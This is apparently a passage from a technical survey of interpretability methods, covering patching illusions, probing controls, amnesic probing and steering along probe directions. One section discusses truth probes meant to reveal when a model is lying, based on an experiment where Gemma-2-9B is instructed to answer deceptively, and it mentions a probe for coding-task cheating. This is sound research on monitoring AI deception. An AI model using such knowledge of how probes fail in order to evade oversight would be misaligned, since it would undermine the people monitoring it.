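| What the researchers patched | Decrease in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Part of it that the output weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Disconnected part of it | 0% | 0.0% |
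| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Part of it that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Part of it that they ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of that answer's lead. Removing the disconnected part of the direction, which has no effect by itself, eliminated most of this effect. We would expect this from the three-unit network.

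Makelov and colleagues then trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change in that MLP's output to the real layer's output. This lowered the logit difference more than the original direction did. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so whether such a patch succeeds seems to depend more on the layer's position than on what it has learned.

The residual direction has better support. Everything earlier layers contribute at the last word passes through the residual stream, so no information can bypass the patch there. The researchers also calculated, without DAS, the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to. Its cosine similarity to the learned direction was 0.78, where 1 means the same direction and two random directions would give about 0.03.

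### Rank-one edits as patches

Patching one direction in an MLP changes the layer's output by a multiple of a single vector, as a ROME edit does. Makelov and colleagues prove that for every such patch, some rank-one edit makes the same change to the MLP's output at the patched token.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* describes directions trained in GPT-2 XL's MLP activations. Patching along one of these directions made the model answer one factual prompt with the answer to another, such as "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. The effect disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction, which doesn't affect the MLP's output, was removed. Patching the whole MLP activation had little effect. The paper also approximates ROME edits with a more flexible intervention on one direction. The approximation was close in layers 20 to 35. Without the disconnected part, every rewrite score was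 below 0.001.

A ROME edit can create a competing pathway through a dormant direction. This could explain how ROME works in layers where tracing shows little sign of the fact, as Hase and colleagues found. Makelov and colleagues do not consider this a fault in ROME, because an edit is supposed to change the model.

### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They argue that these patches reveal facts about how a network represents information, and that even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part. This is because earlier layers determine how activations vary, later weights determine which variations affect the output, and there is no reason for the two to match. A test that removes the disconnected part could therefore reject a direction that carries the variable.

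They apply the test to h3 itself. The output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1), so the part of h3's direction, (0, 0, 1), that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector changes the output by 0.4 instead of 2, or 20% of the original effect. By this standard, h3 would count as an illusion.

The 20% depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues' implementation rescales the readable part to length 1. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that this would make the loss even larger, but the calculation shows that it removes the loss. The rescaled vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5, the patch adds (0, 0.8, 0.4), and the output changes by the full 2.

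Their objection still holds after this correction. In this network, the readable part of the sum of h1 and h2 lies along the same line, so after rescaling it also has the full effect, and the test can't distinguish the sum from h3. Without rescaling, the sum keeps 40% of its effect and h3 only 20%, so the test favours the wrong direction. The test can distinguish more in GPT-2, where the MLP writes 768 numbers instead of one, but it is not conclusive by itself.

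Wu and colleagues also point out that a network can have several correct descriptions. The small network can be described as computing x − x + x, where the sum of h1 and h2 contributes x, their difference contributes −x, and h3 contributes x. If we choose different axes for the hidden layer, the supposedly illusory direction plays the role of h3. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network. They admit that the MLP in GPT-2 could also contain two contributions that cancel, but they find it unlikely because they would expect to find such a pair in every MLP layer between two communicating components, and even random weights produced one.

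Another objection is that the effect is small. Patching the learned MLP direction produced the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the logit difference can fall by half without changing the answer, for example when the right name's probability goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components contribute to the answer, so three effects of this size together would change it.

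Wu and colleagues' own experiments support Makelov and colleagues on this point. Training a direction separately in each head of layer 8 gave 0% accuracy every time, even for the S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. An accuracy near zero therefore cannot show that a single component carries no information.

The criticism of the fact experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so a direction that just returns the source prompt's answer would pass. Wu and colleagues would instead train on many facts and test on others. The criticism matters less for the comparison with ROME, because ROME also makes each edit for a single fact.

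The two teams agree on the main measurements. Wu and colleagues found an accuracy of about 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries almost no information about the names' positions.

### How the training objective inflates the effect

In both the MLP and the residual stream, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the output score, which shows how quickly the score rises in each direction. For small changes,

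effect of patching the whole activation = w · Δ

effect of patching along v = (w · v)(v · Δ)

If a researcher divides the activation into directions at right angles, the effects of those directions add up to the effect of the whole activation. One direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others have a combined effect of the opposite sign. In the small network, where the formulas are exact, the sum of h1 and h2 contributes +2, their difference contributes −2, and h3 contributes +2, for a total of 2.

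Patching has the largest effect along the direction halfway between w and Δ. Suppose Δ is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1). Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1, patching the halfway direction has an effect of about 1.21, and patching the direction at right angles to it has an effect of about −0.21. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This halfway direction combines the first coordinate, which is disconnected, with the second, which is dormant, as in Makelov and colleagues' example.

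Researchers often train DAS with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the source prompt's answer becomes more probable. This rewards a direction for having a larger effect when patched than the whole activation does. To test whether the loss causes this larger effect, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS with several losses from the same starting directions, across 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. One alternative to cross-entropy was a squared error that penalised any departure from T, the effect of replacing the entire prompt.

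They first patched the last layer's output at the last position. Copying the whole activation there gives exactly T, because the model computes its answer from that activation alone. When the direction was trained with cross-entropy, its effect exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. When it was trained with squared error, the median distance from T was only 3.0%.

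Testing on new prompts may not reveal the problem. On held-out templates for the indirect-object task with two names, the cross-entropy direction exceeded T in all 13 cases. Wu and colleagues advise separating training and test examples, which guards against overfitting, but the excess can carry over to new examples.

Inside the six smallest models, patching the cross-entropy direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, patching the direction changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, alone or combined with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T.

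One of the larger discrepancies came from a movie review in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Copying the whole activation at a verb in layer 10 moved the answer by 0.09 T, while patching the learned direction moved it by 0.86 T. When Tanyel and Ayvaz kept all later attention patterns as they were in the base run, the learned direction's effect fell to 0.09 T, so the patch had worked mainly by changing where later heads attended.

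Training with the squared error also produced too large an effect inside the network when the target was T, because a single location normally supplies only part of T. When the target was the effect of the whole activation at the same location, the learned effect ended up close to it. The size of a learned effect therefore depends heavily on the training target. This also affects benchmarks that rank methods by effect size. On CausalGym, one such benchmark, the median DAS score was two to three times the score for copying the whole activation.

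Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend measuring the effect of the whole activation at the same location, both alone and together with another part of the sentence, and using the stronger result as the reference. The researcher then reports the learned effect as a multiple of this reference and attributes anything above 1 to the training objective. If the reference shows no positive effect, a learned effect is not evidence that the model uses the location. They also recommend repeating the patch with attention held fixed.

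By this comparison, the MLP direction in GPT-2 small gives no evidence that the model uses the layer for this task, since patching the whole activation scored −8%. Patching the residual direction has 1.14 times the effect of patching the whole stream. That direction's similarity to what the name movers read is still evidence for it, but the extra 14% adds no further evidence.

The result also depends on which units count as the whole activation. In the three-unit network, patching the sum of h1 and h2 has the same effect as copying all three units, so the comparison does not indicate a problem. It indicates one only if the researcher treats h1 and h2 as the component and leaves out h3. Tanyel and Ayvaz also leave open whether an effect that copying the whole activation does not produce is an illusion or a sign of hidden structure.

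### Stated interventions and error bounds

Each of these effects is an average over particular prompts and patches. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* defines an effect as the expected score over stated distributions of inputs and interventions, so changing either distribution changes the claim. In one experiment, a compressed version of a digit-recognition network agreed with the original in 98.4% of trials when each hidden coordinate had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in 55.9% when the chance was 50%. Similarly, patching a direction may work between sentences with the names reversed but not with activations from unrelated text.

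The measured average also needs an error bound. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the researcher fixes the number of trials n in advance, then with probability 1 − δ the true average is within

√(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n)

of the measured one. For 1,000 trials and 95% confidence, this is 0.043. The guarantee fails if the researcher checks the results along the way and stops when they look good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* therefore uses bounds that hold at every number of trials at once. The simplest version widens the bound to about 0.095 in this example, but a version that adapts to the variation in the scores can be much narrower. For indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small, the two bounds after 2,000 trials were about 0.070 and 0.005.

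In that experiment, restoring only the three name movers recovered 96.4% of the behaviour on average. The narrow bound applies to this recovery, not to the much smaller effect of ablating the same heads.

Searching among candidates makes the bounds too narrow, because the best result will look good partly by chance. With K candidates, a researcher can correct for this by dividing δ by K. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this widens the fixed-n bound from 0.043 to 0.066. DAS searches a continuous range of directions, so K has no obvious value. The researcher can instead learn the direction on one set of prompts and calculate the bound on another.

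Even a valid bound does not show whether the effect comes from the model or from the training objective. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* caps its recovery score at 1, so a direction with an effect of 3 T would score the same as one with an effect of T, and a narrow error bound around that score would not reveal the excess.

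## Probes on transformers trained to match brackets

Like DAS, probing finds directions by training, so a probe can score well for reasons unrelated to how the model works. The probe may have learned to do the task on its own, using the activation only to identify the word. Or it may be detecting another property that correlates with the label. For example, most English plurals end in "s", so a probe for a final "s" would do well on any activation that records whether a noun is plural, even if the model's later layers never used the spelling.

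### Control tasks

To find out how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared a real task with a meaningless one. They took activations from ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they picked a random label for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

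selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy on the real labels, but the largest one learned random labels almost as well, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

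Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they remove ambiguity. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially when the activations come from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

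### Amnesic probing

To test whether a model uses the information a probe can decode, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted that information and measured whether the model got worse at its task. They used BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. In the first experiment, the input included the word to be predicted, and BERT got about 94% of words right.

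The researchers trained a linear probe on BERT's final activations, deleted the directions it used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until the probes did no better than always choosing the most common label. If P projects an activation onto all the deleted directions, then

activation after removal = activation − P × activation

Any deletion can do damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

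| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
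| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that probes can decode but the model does not use. Probes identified them well above the baseline, yet BERT predicted words slightly better without this information. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it.

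They also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the loss from removal, but this result depends on using raw accuracy. If we first subtract the accuracy of always choosing the most common label, the rank correlation across the six properties is about 0.77. The losses also follow exactly the same order as the number of directions deleted, so they may partly reflect how much was deleted. For grammatical relations, the deletion removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions.

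Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With the original method, random deletion this time did more damage than targeted deletion for two of them. They then tried mean projection, which uses average activations to find one direction per label. To remove grammatical relations, they deleted 41 directions, which lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%. Deleting 41 random directions lowered it only to 94.0%. BERT does seem to use this information, but much less than the original loss of 87 points suggested.

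### Brackets and the stack

Researchers rarely know exactly which variables a natural-language task requires. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) avoided this problem by training small transformers on the Dyck language, which consists of strings such as "([{}])", where every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket and the last bracket to open is the first to close.

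A simple program can track such a string with a stack, a list that changes only at one end. It puts each opening bracket on top of the stack and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives. After "([{", the top of the stack is "{", so the only closing bracket that fits is "}". Depth is the number of brackets on the stack, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 over the string "([{}])". Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. The program gives the correct value of all three variables for any string, so labelling mistakes cannot affect the probes.

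The main model has two layers, one attention head per layer and a residual stream of 64 numbers. It learned strings with 20 types of bracket and a depth of up to 10. Sharma and colleagues also trained four models on harder versions, with up to 40 types or a depth of up to 18. All the models scored above 98% on long-distance accuracy, the share of correct closing brackets among pairs at least ten positions apart.

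Top-of-stack was the easiest variable to read. At a closing bracket, the head in the second layer put 98% or more of its attention on the matching opening bracket, and a linear probe on the residual stream identified the top of the stack every time. For depth, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values in the main model. For distance, the correlation was only 0.35, and the predictions had a larger squared error than always guessing the average. Distance is therefore decodable only in that the probe tends to rank larger distances higher.

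### Masking attention and removing subspaces

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the model uses top-of-stack by blocking the second head's attention to the matching opening bracket. They tested whether it uses depth and distance by deleting the subspace they had found with the probe in the residual stream.

| Intervention | Change in long-distance accuracy | Same intervention on a random target |
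|---|---|---|
| Block attention to the top of the stack | −96.7 points | −1.4 points |
| Delete the depth subspace (harder versions) | 0 | Not given |
| Delete 2 distance dimensions | 0 | −19.7 points |
| Delete 8 distance dimensions | −1.5 points | −48.5 points |
| Delete 32 distance dimensions | −45.8 points | −75.1 points |

Blocking attention reduced accuracy to about 4.6% with 20 types of bracket, 3.3% with 30, and 2.2% to 2.7% with 40. Random guessing among the closing brackets would give 5%, 3.3% and 2.5%, so the block seems to have removed all of the model's information about which bracket to close.

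Restoration experiments support this. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket, which made the model choose the wrong closing bracket, and then restored activations at the position where it made that choice. The correct choice recovered fully when they restored activations after the second attention layer, but not at all when they did so before it. The researchers acknowledge that the full recovery was inevitable, because the remaining computation depends only on the restored state. The lack of recovery before that layer is more informative because it shows that the bracket's type had not yet reached this position.

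Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model encodes depth and distance but does not need the decoded directions to predict brackets. In an appendix, they report that deleting the top-of-stack direction from the residual stream also had a much smaller effect than blocking attention. They take this to mean that the model uses top-of-stack in its attention pattern rather than in the residual stream. But the attention head can affect the output only by writing to the residual stream, and the top of the stack alone determines the right closing bracket, so the deletion must have left enough of this information for the model to answer correctly. Since deleting a subspace can miss a variable that the model certainly uses, a small effect for depth does not show that the model does not use depth.

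The timing of the deletion is another problem. The probes read the residual stream after the last layer, and the researchers appear to have deleted the subspaces there too. By then, the second attention head has already found the matching bracket. The head could do this by looking for the latest opening bracket at the current depth, in which case the model would need depth before this step but not afterwards.

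A further experiment supports this possibility. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to, and attends most where the two match best. When Sharma and colleagues deleted the probes' directions from the queries and keys, attention to the top of the stack fell by 0.78 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. They infer that the attention mechanism probably uses the decoded information. But they don't report deleting random directions for comparison in this test, so some of the drop could be general damage.

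Long-distance accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the model uses depth, because the correct type of closing bracket depends only on the top of the stack. Depth matters for other predictions, because a string can end only at depth 0 and no new bracket can open at the maximum depth. Testing those predictions after the deletion would be fairer.

### Sentences from a template

Sharma and colleagues then trained the same kind of transformer on English sentences built from a template. Each sentence has one subject and up to three phrases such as "near the cabinets", and the model has to choose a singular or plural verb. Four models reached at least 99.2% accuracy. A probe identified whether the subject was singular or plural with at least 99% accuracy. Blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced three of the four models to chance accuracy. The fourth also used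 the first layer, and blocking this attention in both layers reduced it to chance too.

This repeats the attention result on a second task, though with models that had never seen ordinary text. It is weaker support for the claim about unused variables, because the only evidence given is probe scores, with no test in which the researchers deleted a decoded subspace.

### Digits of a number in another base

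Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested use without deleting a decoded subspace. They trained three 10-layer transformers to give one digit of a number N in another base B. The prompt also gives the digit's position D, counted from the right starting at 0. The answer has a closed-form solution, meaning a formula that gives it directly:

answer = ⌊N ÷ B^D⌋ mod B

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means taking the remainder after division by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is about 15.9, which rounds down to 15, and the remainder is also 15.

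The models answered 99.83% of new questions correctly, and probes suggested that they followed the formula. At the position of D in the prompt, a linear probe explained all the variation in B^D and 96% of the variation in the quotient, compared with 25% and 50% for a linear prediction from N, B and D themselves. But these quantities were also highly decodable in untrained networks with the same architecture, in some cases almost as much as after training, so high decodability did not show that the models had learned to compute them.

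Darade and Thorat then changed what the output positions could read from the position of D. They ran the model on a second prompt, which differed from the first in just one of the three inputs, and saved the keys and values at D. (A value is what a position passes on when a head attends to it.) They let only the output positions read these saved keys and values.

| Input that differed | Answer to the first prompt | Answer to the second prompt |
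|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The quotient depends on N, B and D. If the output positions had relied on a quotient from this route, changing N or B should have changed the answer. Only changing D had any effect, so the model seems to send only the digit's position through this route.

The quotient could still have reached the output by another route, so Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task alone. They found a set with about 28% of the possible connections that kept 93.4% accuracy. These connections carried N, B and D to the output mostly separately, and nothing from N or B reached the position of D. That position therefore could not hold the quotient in the reduced network, yet the network still answered most questions correctly. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine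 the three inputs, so the model may still compute the quotient there.

### When a removal has little effect

A model can keep using a variable after a researcher has tried to delete it. One reason is that the probe may have read an unused copy, like h3 in the toy network, while the model uses another. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found redundant copies in BERT. Each half of its activation vector held almost as much information about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree as the whole vector. They trained probes with random parts of the input hidden, which encourages a probe to use every copy. Editing activations with these probes changed BERT's predictions in cases where edits with ordinary depth probes had little or no effect.

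Training a new linear probe after the deletion reveals any linear copies that remain in the activation. *LEACE* (2023) gives a method for removing all of them with the smallest possible change to the activations. The method relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every label.

But a variable can be encoded nonlinearly even when the averages are equal. Suppose a variable is 1 when two neurons have the same sign and 0 when their signs differ. If the activations for 1 are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for 0 are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both averages are (0, 0). A linear probe fails and LEACE changes nothing, although a small MLP could compute the variable exactly. A researcher can check for such encodings with a nonlinear probe, preferably with a control task to show how much the probe can memorise. Deleting the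 information is harder. The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) deletes it more thoroughly when it keeps fewer dimensions, but keeping fewer also increases the risk of deleting other information.

Later layers can also rebuild a variable deleted from an earlier one, an effect related to self-repair. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, with all words visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. *LEACE* therefore applies the deletion at every layer in turn. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting random subspaces at every layer left it at 0.69.

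| How the model could still use the variable | Test that could reveal it | Test that could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear copy in the same activation | New linear probe after the deletion | Deleting a random subspace |
| Nonlinear encoding | New nonlinear probe, or swapping the whole activation | New linear probe |
| Copy at another position or on another route | Changing all the routes together | Changing one activation |
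| Later layers rebuild it | Deletion at every layer | New probe at the layer of the deletion |
| Use before the deletion | Deletion in an earlier layer | Deletion in later layers only |

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used new probes, trained on separate data, to measure how completely several intervention methods changed one property in BERT and how little they disturbed another. No method did well on both measures in every layer, and deleting a property was far less reliable than setting it to a different value.

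Sharma and colleagues don't report new probes after their deletions, so copies and nonlinear encodings could both explain the small effects for depth and distance. The model is less likely to have rebuilt the variables if they were deleted after the last layer, but it could then have used them earlier. Darade and Thorat's swap addresses more of these possibilities because it replaces everything that the output positions read from D, including copies and nonlinear encodings. It could miss a duplicate of the quotient on another route, though their search for a smaller network makes this less likely.

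## Truth probes and steering in larger language models

The bracket and digit transformers were simple enough for researchers to know every relevant variable. In larger models, researchers are often most interested in truth, because a probe that can tell true statements from false ones might reveal when a model is lying. They can monitor the model by reading its activations along the direction the probe finds, or steer it by adding that direction to an activation. Steering also tests whether the model uses the direction, because the answer should change if later layers depend on the information along it.

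### Splitting a truth probe into features

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and compared its logits for "True" and "False". The probe is a direction w from a regression of the activations on two labels: whether the statement is true and whether it contains a negation. Scores along w separated true from false statements with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one 98% of the time (chance is 50%).

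To see what w picks up, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second network trained to rewrite each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each entry in the list is a feature. Its direction d stays the same for every prompt, while its strength f depends on the prompt and is usually zero. The SAE in this experiment has 16,384 features.

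The probe's score is then roughly the sum of f × (w · d) over all features. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of w · d, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. They also ranked the features by their effect on behaviour, measured as the average rate at which the difference between the "True" and "False" logits changes as f changes. The two rankings overlapped little. They shared only two of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200, though chance would give even fewer (0.02 and 2.4).

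Alignment (w · d) can be a misleading guide to how much a feature adds to the probe's score, because it ignores the feature's strength, f. In an invented example, a feature with w · d = 0.9 and f = 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score, while one with w · d = 0.3 and f = 5 adds 1.5.

### Which features change the answer

The researchers ablated features by subtracting their contributions from the activation at layer 20, and counted how often the answer flipped between "True" and "False". Removing 16 shared features, which ranked high on both lists, flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing probe-only features, which ranked high only for alignment, flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the order stayed the same but the gap narrowed. Removing shared features then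 flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

They also trained a mask to select the features that contribute most to the probe's score, taking into account how strongly each feature activates. This activation-aware selection flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the features best aligned with the probe. Each set in the table has 16 features.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
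|---|---|---|
| Activation-aware selection | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest estimated effect on behaviour | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

An ablation can also flip answers by breaking the model, so Tiwari and colleagues checked that the output stayed coherent. The model still answered "True" or "False" after every ablation, but a one-word answer doesn't show whether it could still write sensible text. The sizes of the ablations are better evidence that the model wasn't simply broken. Removing the shared features flipped more answers than removing the best-aligned features, even though it took away less of the activation's length (5.7% versus 13.9%).

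The random features are a less useful comparison. Most SAE features are inactive on any given prompt, so removing 16 at random removes almost nothing. Random features that were active on the same prompts would be a stricter control.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that many of the features a probe weights heavily read out the variable but don't drive behaviour. But the activation-aware selection had the largest effect on both the probe's score and the model's answers, even though its training used only the probe's score. Removing the whole direction w also flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction affects behaviour. The experiment shows that a researcher can't tell from the probe's weights alone which features matter.

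It is less clear that the shared features represent whether a statement is true. In a run on 800 statements, ablating them flipped 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This is partly because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, but a larger share of the "True" answers flipped (12%) than of the "False" ones (4%). Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Features that favour the word "True" regardless of the statement could produce the same pattern.

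These results come from a preprint and cover one model, one layer and one SAE. The method also does not work for every probe. When Tiwari and colleagues tried it on a probe for cheating on coding problems in Qwen3-8B, the SAE preserved only 26% of the probe's score. Removing 50 selected features changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, but only 2.1% on the original activations.

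The choice of probe also affects which features appear important. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on the same truth task with different amounts of regularization, a penalty on large weights. Every probe classified at least 98% of its training examples correctly. But of all the features in the top 30 for either the unpenalized probe or the most heavily penalized one, only 7% were in the top 30 for both.

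### Steering Pythia along the probe's direction

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, asked at what point in a model's training a probe's direction starts to work for steering. The experiment used six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight checkpoints (copies saved during training) from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The models had to pick the right answer in four kinds of short task, for example despite distracting words or a learned preference for another answer.

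The first measure is the AUROC of a logistic regression probe on held-out examples. It was at least 0.990 for every model from the first checkpoint on.

The second measure is the effect of steering. Xun added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the activation that the probe reads. The outcome was the change in the answer score, which is the right answer's logit minus the highest logit among all other tokens. Xun then compared this change with the changes produced by random directions of the same length:

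z = (average change from the probe's direction − average change from random directions) ÷ standard deviation of the changes from random directions

A z between −2 and 2 counts as null-equivalent, meaning that the probe's direction had no more effect than a random one. Of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, 43 were null-equivalent. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering made the right answer less likely. Steering helped only in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, and the effect was gone by step 16,000. Chance alone would put about two of the 48 values outside the range from −2 to 2.

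Xun concludes that models represent the variable more and more strongly along the probe's direction while their later computation increasingly ignores it. A third measure in the same paper makes this doubtful. It is the AUROC of the model's own answer score, which shows how well the output tracks the right answer. For the model with 2.8 billion parameters, the results were:

| Training step | AUROC of the model's answer score | Steering z |
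|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.534 | −2.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.517 | −2.48 |
| 4,000 | 0.519 | 0.00 |
| 8,000 | 0.621 | −0.91 |
| 16,000 | 0.687 | +0.75 |
| 32,000 | 0.791 | +0.72 |
| 64,000 | 0.857 | +0.45 |
| 143,000 | 0.968 | −0.56 |

Steering along the probe's direction had no detectable effect at the early checkpoints, which is unsurprising because the model could hardly do the task. By the last checkpoint its output tracked the right answer closely, so some part of its computation must have carried the variable to the output. Steering still had no detectable effect, which shows that the probe's direction is a poor means of changing the variable, not that the model ignores the variable.

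The edits may also have been too weak. The largest average effect of steering anywhere was 0.016 logits. Random edits of the same length typically changed the score by 0.029 in the model with 6.9 billion parameters and 0.033 in the largest one, so an edit of this length does little in any direction. Xun reports that stronger edits along the probe's direction had no effect either. That result would be more convincing with a positive control, meaning some other direction that does change the answer at the same strength.

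The high AUROC after only 1,000 steps also needs a control. Darade and Thorat found that probes could read some variables almost as well from untrained networks as from trained ones, and Xun's probes may likewise pick up information that comes directly from the wording of the prompt.

Xun set the analysis plan before collecting the main data, which did not clearly support either of the two hypotheses about when steering would start to work. The main results come from one model family, and a replication on two sizes of OLMo-2 gave weaker results in the same direction. The paper is a preprint, and its tasks are very different from open-ended conversation.

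### Why a good probe can be a poor handle

A probe's direction can fail at steering because the best way to detect a variable is often to cancel out noise. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, y + 3n and n, where y is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and n is unrelated noise that averages zero for both. The mean difference (the average activation for true statements minus that for false ones) points along (1, 0), because the averages differ only in the first coordinate. The best probe subtracts three times the second coordinate from the first, which gives exactly y. Its direction, scaled to length 1, is about (0.32, −0.95).

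If later layers read only the first coordinate, adding the probe's direction changes what they read by 0.32, while adding the mean difference at the same length changes it by 1, because most of the probe's direction lies in a coordinate that contains nothing about truth. If later layers performed the same subtraction as the probe, adding its direction would steer the model more effectively. Experiments are needed to determine which of these happens in a trained model.

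Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They set the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked better with directions closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best probe changed the answer score only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference for truthfulness, but steered about as well for sentiment.

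This could help explain why Tiwari and colleagues found an effect and Xun did not. The direction w comes from a regression that makes it similar to a mean difference, while Xun steered with the weights of a logistic regression probe. The two experiments also used different models, tasks and types of intervention, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Directions for the same variable can differ in how well they steer a model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. It reports that steering Llama-3.1-8B with the direction that best separated the two outcomes scored only 0.156 and produced refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four probes, one for each kind of conflict, scored 0.530. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) finds that steering usually works best in an earlier layer than probing does, before the model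 has committed to a particular token.

Some directions that probes can read also strongly affect the model's output when used for steering. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction for language to a small Qwen model made 99.4% of its output Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random directions of the same length. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a direction for whether an answer is correct. Moving from the strongest push against this direction to the strongest push along it changed the model's results by 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. Only steering can show whether a direction with a high probe score also affects the output.

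### Counting in a vision transformer

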